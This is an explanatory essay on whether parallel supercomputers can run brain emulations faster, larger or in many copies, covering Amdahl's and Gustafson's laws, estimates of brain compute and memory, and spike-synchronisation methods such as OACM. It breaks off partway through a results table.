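# Whether parallel hardware can scale brain-like minds and their copies

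## What splitting, speeding up and copying a mind mean

Parallel computing uses many processors at the same time on one problem. The largest parallel computers have millions of processors, and neuroscientists use them to simulate brains by calculating the activity of a network of nerve cells from moment to moment. An emulation would be a simulation that reproduces a brain's activity closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that an emulation would have to include the wiring between the nerve cells, some of the brain's other cells and its hormones, the activity that results, and the changes that activity makes to the wiring. No model yet includes all of these.

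An emulated mind would be software, so its operators could give it more hardware. The extra hardware might let them run a larger mind, with more nerve cells than the original, or run the same mind faster, so that a day's thinking takes an hour. It might also let them run more copies of the mind, each with its own ongoing activity. The same options exist for artificial systems that resemble brains only loosely, including the large language models that already serve many users at once.

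People often conflate these questions. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, an undated post on the hardware that human-level AI would need, argues that many processors will help if intelligence is a parallel task but not if it is a strongly serial one. Since the brain is enormously parallel, the post concludes that the hardware "is basically here". The brain's parallelism is a good reason to think that many processors can run a brain-sized network, but it does not follow that a thousand times as many would run it a thousand times faster. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats more brains, faster brains and larger brains as separate, competing uses of a given amount of computing power, and notes that the returns on them may differ a good deal.

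### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals other neurons with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Large simulations usually reduce each one to a single voltage. Incoming spikes push the voltage up or down, and between spikes it leaks back towards a resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage drops. The cerebellum is a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. For one type of cell there, *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) sets the threshold at −50 millivolts and the reset at −70, followed by a millisecond in which the cell cannot fire again. Yudkowsky also gives a millisecond as the least time a real neuron needs to recover from a spike. A modern processor performs millions of operations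 in that time.

A synapse is the contact through which a spike in one neuron affects another, and its strength is called its weight. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) holds the current record for size, with 86 billion simulated neurons and 100 trillion synapses, a little under 1,200 per neuron. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity, the lasting change in synapses that activity causes and the basis of learning, because they judged that there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. The weights therefore stay fixed throughout a run, so the network cannot learn anything that lasts.

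A spike also takes time to affect the receiving neuron. This transmission delay varies with the length of the path. Simulators advance in small steps, commonly a tenth of a millisecond of brain time. In CerebroSim, the delays on spike messages range from 1 to 354 steps and average about 76. Delays are useful because the computer can do other work while it sends a message that isn't due for 76 steps.

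### The parts of a parallel computer

A supercomputer is a network of nodes. Each node is a computer with its own processors and memory, or a "computer in a box", as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory puts it in an introductory tutorial on parallel computing. LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that ran CerebroSim, has 22,680 nodes, each with 608 cores (processing units that can work independently). Cores can access their own node's memory directly, but they must wait for a message when they need data from another node.

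The wait for a message depends on latency and bandwidth. Latency is the time before a message starts to arrive, whatever its size. Bandwidth is the data moved per second once the transfer has started. On LineShine, Feng and colleagues measured a latency of 1.07 microseconds for a single hop and a bandwidth between nodes of up to 381 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Their average spike message is only 357 bytes, which takes a nanosecond or two to transfer at that bandwidth, so the latency is at least 500 times longer than the transfer. More bandwidth would hardly shorten the wait for such a message. The Livermore tutorial recommends packing small messages into larger ones, and brain simulators do this a lot.

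Both terms also apply to memory, because a processor waits for data even from its own node. Schons considers this traffic, rather than arithmetic, the main computational bottleneck for brain models today.

### The real-time factor

To compare a simulation with a living brain one needs a measure of speed. Wall-clock time is the time that passes in the computer room. Model time is the stretch of brain time that the simulation covers. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define the real-time factor as

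real-time factor = wall-clock time / model time

A factor of 1 means the simulation keeps pace with a living brain, as it must to control a robot. A factor of 10 means one second of brain activity takes ten seconds to compute, and a factor of 0.1 means it takes a tenth of a second. Some writers invert the ratio and divide simulated time by wall-clock time. *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) reports a real-time factor that rises from 0.0036 to 0.150 as the number of processes grows from 1 to 64. In the convention used here, the factor falls from about 278 to about 7.

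Speed measurements normally leave out the time spent building the network. They may also skip the start of the run. For example, *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) discards the first tenth of a second of model time, when the activity may not yet have settled, and then times ten seconds.

Speedup is the wall-clock time a simulation takes on one processor divided by the wall-clock time it takes on many, so it doesn't measure how fast the simulation runs compared with a brain. In *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks* (2013), one second of activity in a network with 204 million synapses took 828 seconds to simulate on a single core and 20 seconds on 128 cores. The speedup was about 41, but the simulation on 128 cores was still 20 times slower than real time.

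### Amdahl's law and the faster mind

The classic explanation for why 128 cores did not give a speedup of 128 comes from Gene Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl noted that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on managing data, and that these operations appeared to be sequential, each waiting for the one before. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even if the rest of the work took no time, the whole job could run only five to seven times faster than on a sequential machine.

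Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the argument fits in one line. Let a job take one unit of time on a single processor, and let p be the fraction of it that can be divided. The rest, 1−p, takes as long as before. With n processors the divisible part shrinks to p/n, so the speedup is

S = 1 / ((1−p) + p/n)

If 99 hours of a 100-hour job can be divided among processors, then p = 0.99. Ten processors finish the job 9.2 times faster than one processor, a hundred finish it 50 times faster, and a thousand finish it 91 times faster. The remaining hour can't be divided, so the speedup never reaches 100, however many processors are added.

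This law applies to speeding up a mind, because the mind stays the same size while the hardware grows. Computer scientists use the term strong scaling for running a problem of fixed size on more processors to finish it sooner. With perfect strong scaling, doubling the processors halves the run time. In the 204-million-synapse network, each doubling made the run about 1.7 times faster. If the whole shortfall came from work that was not divided among the processors, that work would be only 1.6% of the total.

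The undivided part of the work probably did not cause all of the lost speed. Amdahl's formula has no term for communication, which can grow as processors are added, until an extra processor may add more time than it saves. If anything, then, the formula overestimates the speedup. The computer scientist János Végh has used Amdahl's law to argue that large brain simulations face a hard limit, but that limit depends on the size of the undivided part and has to be calculated.

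### Gustafson's reply and the larger mind

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to break Amdahl's law. Three physics programs reached speedups of 1,016, 1,020 and 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Their serial shares were 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of roughly 110 to 200.

The explanation is that the Sandia group had enlarged the problems. Gustafson argued that people rarely buy a bigger machine to run the same problem. They choose a finer grid or a longer simulation and keep the running time about the same. The divisible work then grows with the machine, while the serial part (loading the program, for example) stays roughly constant. If s is the serial share of the time on a parallel machine with n processors, a single processor would take s + (1−s)n times as long to do the enlarged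 job. Gustafson calls this ratio the scaled speedup. The table compares the two formulas for a serial share of 1%. The comparison is a little loose because Amdahl's share refers to the time on one processor and Gustafson's to the time on many.

| Processors | Speedup on a fixed problem (Amdahl) | Scaled speedup on a growing problem (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 |
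| 10,000 | 99 | 9,900 |

Amdahl's law still means that a mind of fixed size with a 1% serial share would never run 100 times faster, however many processors it used. Gustafson's formula describes a larger mind. The matching test is weak scaling, which enlarges the problem in step with the number of processors. If weak scaling is perfect, the running time stays the same.

Brain simulation has mostly followed Gustafson's pattern. According to *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (2014), neuroscientists typically fill a supercomputer's memory with the largest network that fits. Yamaura and colleagues did this on Japan's K computer, enlarging their model of the cerebellum in proportion as they went from 1,024 nodes to 82,944, up to 68 billion neurons. The network grew 81-fold, but the time to compute one second of its activity rose only from 456 seconds to 578. The calculations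 for neurons and synapses took as long as before, and communication accounted for the increase.

This is a good result by the standard of weak scaling. Using 81 times the hardware made it possible to simulate a human-sized cerebellum, but the simulation ran no faster. At a real-time factor of 578, a minute of activity would have taken almost ten hours to simulate, and Yamaura and colleagues concluded that they could not practically simulate the kinds of learning that take an animal hours or days.

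CerebroSim did better on both tests. Its weak scaling was 91% efficient from 144 to 18,432 nodes, or 77% with start-up and shutdown included. Its strong scaling for the whole brain was 94% efficient, but only from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes, because the model does not fit in the memory of fewer. Over that range, four times the hardware made the simulation about 3.8 times faster.

Changing a network's size also inevitably changes its dynamics, according to *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021), which therefore treats strong scaling as the more relevant test for models of natural size. Researchers can limit the effect. *Modeling neuron-astrocyte interactions in neural networks using distributed simulation* (2025) added cells but held the expected number of connections per cell constant to keep activity at the same level. Neuroscience would still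 have to establish whether a brain with twice the neurons would think better, because good weak scaling is evidence only about the computer.

### Copies

Copies of a mind that do not communicate are easy to run in parallel. Programmers call such a job "embarrassingly parallel" because it consists of many similar tasks that need little or no coordination. A second machine can run a second copy, and neither has to wait for the other. This doubles the total amount of thinking, but each copy thinks no faster than before.

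Finding memory for copies is harder. The cerebellum model took up to 9.6 of the 16 gigabytes on each node of the K computer, so a second copy with its own full set of data would not have fitted. Copies can share data that none of them changes, such as fixed synaptic weights. But each copy must store its own current activity, and once plasticity alters the weights, they can share less.

Yudkowsky points out that a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse is not always true. Hardware that runs one mind at ten times normal speed could instead run ten copies at normal speed, if it had enough memory, but ten machines that each run one copy at normal speed cannot in general be combined into one fast mind. Whether the ten copies could still do the fast mind's work depends on how far that work can be divided among them, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization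 constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues in the case of research.

### Why the brain's parallelism does not settle the matter

Specialists disagree about how well parallel computers suit brain simulation. In *Neuroscience, computing, performance, and benchmarks*, Aimone, Awile and colleagues (2023) think massively parallel computers are reasonably well suited to it because brains inherently operate in parallel. *neuroAIx-Framework* (2023), which describes a machine built for such simulations, starts from the expectation that strong scaling, or running a simulation of fixed size faster by adding nodes, should fail because simulating neurons depends largely on communication. On this view, a small cluster of busy nodes may sometimes outperform a large one. In the paper's experiments, larger clusters did run faster, but by much less than their size would suggest.

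Both views can be right because they concern different things. Within a single step of a tenth of a millisecond, billions of neurons can update at once, and that work divides very well among processors. But a second of brain activity contains 10,000 such steps, and a neuron's state at each step depends on its previous state and the spikes that have reached it since. More processors can compute each step faster but cannot reduce the number of steps, and dividing the network more finely makes more of its spikes cross between processors. In CerebroSim, the average process sends its spikes to about 19,000 others. Aimone and colleagues add that processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. Since then, computers have become much more parallel but not much faster, which helps with the work within each step but does little to speed up a long sequence of steps.

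How much a mind gains from more processors therefore depends on quantities that one can estimate. The estimate starts with what a brain must compute, store and send. These requirements determine which processes have to wait for which others, and where to cut the network so that they wait least. The waiting time limits how fast one mind can run. Simulations of a square millimetre of cortex can test that limit, while whole-brain simulations test the limits on size. The next step is to choose the hardware and work out how many copies fit in its memory, with language models as a case already in operation. The last step is to decide whether to use a given machine for more copies, more speed or a larger mind.

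## Listing what a brain must compute, store and send

The first question is how much of the brain's machinery the program has to represent. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. Four of them span the range relevant here. A functional model tracks the average activity of groups of neurons. A point-neuron model, the kind used in most large simulations, tracks each neuron's voltage and spikes but ignores its shape. A branching-neuron model divides each cell's dendrites, the branches that receive signals, into thousands of compartments with their own voltages and currents. A molecular model follows single molecules. The table gives the paper's estimates for running a human brain at normal speed (10¹⁵ is a thousand trillion, and adding one to the exponent multiplies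 the number by ten).

| Level | Items tracked | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 10¹³ connections between groups | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| Point neuron | 10¹⁵ synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Branching neuron | 10¹⁵ compartments, ten variables each | 10,000 | 10²² |
| Molecular | 10²⁵ molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

Going from point neurons to branching neurons adds only a quarter to the memory but multiplies the arithmetic by a factor probably nearer 1,000 than the 10,000 implied by the roadmap's figures. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, noticed that the roadmap's entry for point neurons does not match its own inputs. With 10¹⁵ synapses and ten operations per synapse a thousand times a second, the total should be 10¹⁹ operations per second.

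The roadmap has no column for message traffic, which changes by yet another factor. Dividing a neuron into compartments adds no traffic between computers if all the compartments are on the same computer, because other neurons still receive only its spikes. In a molecular model, chemicals drift through the space between cells, so computers that hold neighbouring pieces of tissue would have to exchange data at every time step, even when no neuron fires.

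Nobody knows which level of detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that there is a "scale separation", a level below which a simple summary can replace the details, much as one can emulate a computer chip's logic without modelling its electric currents. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most attendees put that level between point neurons and a model of branching neurons that also includes the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. Two thought that protein-level detail might be necessary at first. Carlsmith cautions that the attendees were not a random sample.

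### Multiplying out the inventory

The inventory below uses point neurons, the level for which there are whole-brain runs to compare it with. For simulators that advance in fixed steps, Sandberg and Bostrom give a cost formula with two parts, which in words is

operations per second = (neurons × steps per second × operations per update) + (synapses × firing rate × operations per synaptic event)

A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse. The first part of the formula covers the neurons, which the program updates at every step. The second part covers the synapses, which require computation only when a spike arrives.

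The neuron count of 86 billion is fairly well established, but the synapse count is less certain. Most estimates that Carlsmith found lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. The lower figure, 100 trillion, is also the size of the CerebroSim run.

Firing rates are harder to estimate. Recordings from living brains mostly show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, but electrodes tend to pick up the more active neurons. The brain's energy use is a better guide to the average, because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith relies on this calculation and settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Some older estimates assumed 100, which by itself inflates the result at least a hundredfold.

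An emulation's time step depends on how precisely spikes must be timed. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on the order in which spikes arrive, with a precision of 5 milliseconds. Ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's currents, open in about 0.1 milliseconds. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that an emulation probably needs steps shorter than about a millisecond.

| | Low | Middle | High |
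|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Mean firing rate (per second) | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spikes sent per second | 8.6 billion | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synaptic events per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Operations per synaptic event | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Time step (milliseconds) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neuron updates per second | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ | 8.6 × 10¹⁴ |
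| Operations per update | 5 | 5 | 120 |
| **Total operations per second** | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Bytes per synapse | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total memory (terabytes)** | 500 | 800 | 8,000 |
| **Memory traffic (terabytes per second)** | 50 | 800 | 8,000 |

In the middle case, 86 billion neurons × 10,000 steps × 5 operations comes to 4.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The synapses add 100 trillion × 1 spike × 10 operations, or 10¹⁵. The neurons therefore need about four times as many operations as the synapses, although there are more than a thousand synapses for every neuron. A typical neuron fires once in 10,000 steps but needs an update at every step. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program might avoid this by collecting a neuron's inputs over many steps and then calculating when it would have fired.

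The simplest spiking model, which tracks a single voltage that leaks away over time, takes five operations per update. The high case uses the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the currents through a neuron's membrane and takes 120 operations for each tenth of a millisecond simulated.

The memory figure is the synapse count times the bytes per synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom allow eight bytes, four to identify the connected neuron and four for the synapse's state. Four bytes can identify only 4.3 billion neurons, which is enough if each computer numbers only the neurons it holds. The low case uses five bytes, the roadmap's figure for connections in its functional model. The neurons add only 1.2 terabytes, at 14 bytes each.

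Every extra byte per synapse adds 100 terabytes, so storing plasticity could take a lot of memory. Sandberg and Bostrom think a handful of state variables per synapse would cover most of the learning effects observed so far, but they had no firm estimate in 2008.

The last row assumes that each synaptic event fetches that synapse's bytes from memory once. Real programs also write data back and fetch more than they need, so this figure is a minimum.

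### Carlsmith's estimate of the arithmetic

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many operations per second would be enough to do any task a brain can do.

Carlsmith most trusts the mechanistic method, which, like the inventory, adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signals. The argument for it is that processes inside a cell can affect behaviour only through the signals the cell sends to others. Multiplying 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second by 1 to 100 operations per event gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. One operation is enough to add a synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, while a hundred are enough to also model how the current through the synapse rises and fades. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning adds no more than the same number again. The bottom of this range is below the table's low case because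 it assumes that fewer operations are needed to determine when neurons fire.

The functional method starts with a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already do, then scales up the computation required to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, for example, estimated a billion calculations per second for the retina and 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit to set a ceiling of about 2 × 10²² bit-erasing operations per second. The communication method infers computing capacity from the traffic between neurons, and Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

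Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform a brain's tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10%. These are estimates of how much would suffice, and the minimum could be much smaller, just as a bridge might be built with fewer bricks than an old one contains.

The biggest uncertainty that could raise the estimate concerns dendrites. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a very detailed model of one cortical neuron. They needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's estimate, about 20 billion operations per second, which would come to about 2 × 10²¹ per second for the whole brain. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single small hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith gives the result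 limited weight, partly because a more thorough search might find a smaller network that does as well.

Simulating dendrites may add little computation if the program processes every input at every step. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function that takes ten operations, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs first pass through ten branches, each with its own function, the total rises only to 1,120. But if the program handles synapses only when spikes arrive, as in the inventory, and still has to evaluate every branch at every step, a few hundred branches per neuron could multiply the computation by a hundred or more.

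### Doing the brain's job without copying its parts

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, arrives at far less hardware because he asks a different question, namely how much artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. AGI here means a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes thinks such a system would need at most 10¹⁴ operations per second and gives a 75% chance that one 2023 gaming PC could run it at human speed.

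Byrnes first lowers Carlsmith's inputs to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, with one operation per event. In the second and more important part of the argument, Byrnes argues that a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithms could run them directly, using perhaps 100 times less computation than simulating the neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can by simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor. Byrnes does not justify the factor of 100, and nobody has the brain's algorithms yet.

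Byrnes cuts the memory estimate even more, to roughly 10 gigabytes, some 80,000 times less than the middle case above. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and Byrnes guesses that a person's share of that knowledge would compress to about 10 billion bits. Scaling this up to the whole cortex gives the 10-gigabyte figure. In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader brought up Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes also admitted to having confused the useful information a brain holds with the capacity it needs to learn, which may include room for a great many hypotheses that turn out to be wrong.

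Byrnes left the 75% unchanged, though 100 gigabytes would no longer fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory on the PC's graphics card. One commenter objected that there is a trade-off between compact storage and fast computation, so a program that ran efficiently would need far more memory than it takes to store the information in it. By the commenter's estimate, a model with 100 trillion synapses would need about 100 such cards just to fetch its data fast enough.

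The estimate is relevant to brain-like artificial systems but has little bearing on emulating a particular person, whose memories and habits may depend on the wiring that such an algorithm would leave out.

### Counting signals

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) measures the brain by its communication. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. It comes from a supercomputer benchmark in which the machine searches a huge random network by following the links, or edges, from point to point. The arithmetic is trivial, so the score depends mostly on how fast the machine moves data. In a brain, the edges are synapses, and a spike traverses them:

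TEPS = synapses × average spikes per second

With 180 to 320 trillion synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain scores between 18 and 640 trillion per second. This score measures the same quantity as the synaptic events in the inventory, where the middle case is 100 trillion. The best computer in late 2014 scored about 23 trillion, near the bottom of the brain's range.

The measure leaves out signals within neurons and assumes that a spike carries no more information than one step of the benchmark, although the exact timing of a spike may matter. It also treats the average firing rate of synapses as equal to that of neurons, which would be wrong if busy neurons had unusually many or few synapses. Each point in the benchmark's network has about 32 links, while a neuron has thousands, but AI Impacts expects this to make little difference.

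TEPS also leaves out delay, which is a more serious omission for the speed of a mind. It measures a total per second, but a brain simulation has to deliver each spike in time for the step in which it takes effect. A machine with a high total could still deliver many spikes late.

### When arithmetic is not the scarce resource

A computer that can do a brain's arithmetic may still lack the memory or communication to run a brain. The estimates of operations per second assume that both are adequate, so Carlsmith explicitly warns against treating operations per second alone as sufficient, as people often do.

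The graphics card in Byrnes's example shows how far off the answer can be. It performs 83 trillion operations per second, reads a terabyte per second from its memory and holds 24 gigabytes. For the middle case of the inventory, at the speed of a living brain, the number of cards needed would be

- 64 for the arithmetic (5.3 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 8.3 × 10¹³)
- 800 for the memory traffic (800 terabytes per second ÷ 1)
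- about 33,000 for the memory itself (800 terabytes ÷ 24 gigabytes).

Someone who considered only the arithmetic would buy about 500 times too little hardware. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, storing the synaptic weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step. That works only when the wiring follows a rule, and a particular person's synapses presumably don't.

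Communication can fall short in the same way. Carlsmith reports that AI Impacts found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion arithmetic operations per second in a small set of computers. At that ratio, a machine with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach 1.7 trillion TEPS, a tenth of the lowest estimate for the brain.

Counting only arithmetic is sometimes reasonable. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) forecasts when emulation might arrive and counts only processing, because he expects that enough storage will very likely be available many years earlier. His forecast centres on roughly the branching-neuron level, which by the roadmap's estimates needs thousands of times more arithmetic than point neurons but nearly the same memory. With point neurons and sparse spikes, however, memory becomes the limit before arithmetic does.

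The 33,000 cards that hold the middle-case brain would use only 0.2% of their arithmetic capacity to run it at the speed of a living brain. Their arithmetic capacity alone could run the same mind hundreds of times faster, but the cards would also have to read memory faster and exchange spikes more often, and they have less spare capacity for both.

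## Finding which processes must wait and where to cut

The 33,000 cards would have to exchange spikes to run one brain, and they could work between exchanges only if no neuron needed those spikes immediately. Simulators divide the neurons among processes, which are running programs with their own memory. One node can run several processes. Each process updates its own neurons and must sometimes wait for spikes from other processes. How often it waits depends on the transmission delays and on which neurons share a process.

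### How a delay lets regions run apart

Suppose that regions A and B run on separate processes, that both advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and that the shortest delay on any connection between them is 1 millisecond. The earliest spike in either region comes at the end of the first step, at 0.1 milliseconds, and cannot affect the other region before 1.1 milliseconds. Each region can therefore calculate its first ten steps, up to 1.0 milliseconds, without any data from the other.

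After the tenth step, the processes exchange all the spikes of the last millisecond, along with the time of each. B enters the spike from 0.3 milliseconds as an input for step 13, and both regions run the next ten steps. The result is the same as if they had exchanged spikes after every step, but a second of brain time takes 1,000 exchanges instead of 10,000.

*Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules* describes this method in NEST, an open-source simulator that neuroscientists have developed for about 25 years. NEST finds the shortest delay in the network and exchanges spikes at that interval.

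A program can also use the delay to hide the time messages take. MONET, the simulator in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*, exchanges spikes at intervals of half the shortest delay, which is every five steps in the example. The spikes from steps 1 to 5 travel while the processes calculate steps 6 to 10, and none of them affects a neuron before step 11. This doubles the number of exchanges, but the processors keep calculating during each one. Feng and colleagues explain that CerebroSim also overlaps messages with calculation.

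All this depends on the shortest delay being longer than one step, and often it isn't. Of the three test networks in *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations*, only one meets this condition, with a shortest delay of 1.5 milliseconds, or 15 steps. In the other two, a patch of cortex and a model of several cortical areas, the shortest delay is a single step, so the processes must exchange spikes at every step. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* reports the same obstacle for a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex.

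If the whole network uses one exchange interval, a few fast synapses can thus slow the whole simulation, even if each joins two neurons on the same process. Two processes need to exchange spikes only as often as the shortest delay *between* them requires, and long connections have long delays. At 10 metres per second, a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres, which is 100 steps. If the cut ran only through connections of that length, the two sides could calculate 100 steps between exchanges.

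### Electrical junctions, learning and diffuse signals

Some neurons are joined by gap junctions, channels that carry electric current directly between them. The current depends on both neurons' voltages at every moment, without delay, so neither neuron can be calculated alone, even for a single step. *Using ODE waveform-relaxation methods to efficiently include gap junctions* (Bolten and Hahne, 2021) handles this by iteration. Each process calculates its own neurons over a short interval, using assumed voltages for their neighbours throughout that interval. The processes then exchange the calculated voltages and repeat the interval with these better values until the results stop changing. In NEST, this was faster and more accurate than a solution without iteration.

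The method still needs several exchanges for each interval, and the processes must send voltages even when no neuron fires. But gap junctions join cells that touch, so if a program kept neighbouring cells in the same process, few gap junctions would cross between processes.

Plasticity doesn't have to add messages, even though the change in a synapse usually depends on the activity of both neurons. The program can store the synapse with the receiving neuron, where the sender's spikes have to arrive anyway, so the information about both neurons is in one place. The program also doesn't have to keep the synapse's weight up to date all the time, since it only has an effect when a spike arrives.

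Postponing the update is harder when the learning rule depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, which changes at every step. *Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules* considers two options. The program can update every synapse at regular intervals no longer than the shortest delay, or it can wait for a spike and then process everything since the last one. With 100 trillion synapses and a shortest delay of 1 millisecond, regular updates would mean at least 10¹⁷ updates per second of brain time, a thousand times the number of synaptic events in the inventory's middle case. Waiting avoids nearly all of these updates, but the program must store each neuron's recent voltages. If spikes arrive at a synapse once a second, it may have to store 10,000 values per neuron.

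Substances such as dopamine spread through the tissue and influence many synapses at once. NEST includes learning rules with such a "third factor", according to *Deploying and Optimizing Embodied Simulations of Large-Scale Spiking Neural Networks*. The neurons that release the substance may be scattered over many processes, which makes the signal awkward to divide. But a synapse responds to the local concentration, whichever neuron released the substance, and concentrations change slowly compared with voltages. The processes could therefore probably exchange a few totals occasionally, with little overhead. This reasoning would not apply to a model that followed individual molecules.

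### Three ways to keep the pieces in step

Most simulators use fixed time steps. *Communication Sparsity in Distributed Spiking Neural Network Simulations to Improve Scalability* divides each step into a computation phase and an exchange phase. Processes that exchange spikes must first reach the same step, so the slowest one delays the rest. In the version of NEST that *The NEST Dry-Run Mode* describes, every process sends its new spikes to every other process, whether or not the other needs them. All processes reserve the same amount of space for these spikes, set by the busiest process, so a burst of activity in one region makes every message larger.

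An event-driven program updates a neuron only when a spike arrives, which saves work if spikes are rare. In the inventory's middle case, a neuron receives about 1,160 spikes per second, so updating it on arrival takes about a ninth of the 10,000 updates that fixed steps would take. In the high case, a neuron has ten times as many synapses and receives about 11,600 spikes per second, so updating it on arrival no longer saves work.

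Event-driven programs also have to process events in the right order. If a neuron has an input due at 5.0 milliseconds, the program can't process it until it has ruled out an input due at 4.9 from any of the other thousand or so senders. Neurons that are connected, even indirectly, therefore have to wait for one another, which is harder to organise than moving all neurons forward by a common time step.

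The remaining option, which computer scientists call optimistic simulation, is to run ahead without waiting and correct mistakes afterward. Each process saves its past states, and if a spike arrives too late, the process goes back to the moment when the spike should have taken effect and recalculates from there. Corrections can multiply, because a process that goes back may have already sent spikes that should never have existed, and the receivers must then go back too. Brain regions differ in activity, so processes with little to do can run far ahead of busy ones, which means more states to save and more work to throw away.

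### Running ahead with corrections: OACM

*OACM* (Optimistic Asynchronous Communication Model; Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines optimistic simulation with fixed steps. The processes synchronise once per "window" of several steps and run without waiting in between. The program records each neuron's state at every step of the window, including its voltage, its inputs and how much longer it must rest after its last spike.

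The correction works neuron by neuron. Each spike message contains the step at which the sender fired. The receiving process adds the delay to that step to find when the spike takes effect. If that step is still to come, the process adds the synapse's weight to the neuron's input for that step, and nothing needs correcting.

Now suppose that a neuron has reached step 112 when a message arrives about a spike fired at step 100 with a delay of 8. The spike should have taken effect at step 108. The program

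1. adds the weight to the neuron's stored input for step 108
2. restores the neuron's state at step 107
3. recalculates steps 108 to 111 with the corrected input, and then step 112
4. compares the spikes the neuron fires now with those it fired the first time.

If the neuron originally fired at step 110 but no longer does, its process sends an anti-spike, a message that subtracts what the false spike added. If the neuron now fires at a step where it was silent before, the process sends the missing spike. Neurons that the late message did not affect keep their results.

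Connection delays can also limit how far corrections spread. On a connection with a delay of 20, the false spike from step 110 would take effect at step 130. If the receiving neuron has only reached step 115, the anti-spike cancels an input it has not used yet, and the chain of corrections ends there. With a delay of 3, the false spike would already have taken effect at step 113, and the receiving neuron would have to go back too.

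At the end of the window, every process stops until it has received all outstanding messages. The processes then determine the longest correction any of them still needs, go back that far together and continue. No correction can reach further back, so the program can delete the older records. At the inventory's 14 bytes per neuron per step, a window of 20 steps would take 280 bytes per neuron, compared with about 9,300 bytes for its synapses. The records would be much larger if the synapses were plastic, because going back would also mean undoing changes to the weights.

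In the tests, longer windows at first reduced the running time, although they led to more corrections. Beyond 20 steps, or 2 milliseconds, the gain disappeared. A window of that length requires 500 synchronisations per second of brain time, even in a network whose shortest delay would otherwise require 10,000.

The main test was a model of the marmoset brain with 116 areas, 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses, run for 1.5 seconds of model time. OACM is built on CORTEX, a simulator for large networks that uses fixed steps. It was up to 1.4 times faster than CORTEX, a peak it reached on 116 nodes, where CORTEX had begun to slow down. The comparison with NEST looks much more impressive:

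| Nodes | NEST (seconds) | OACM (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 72.1 | 18.0 | 4 |
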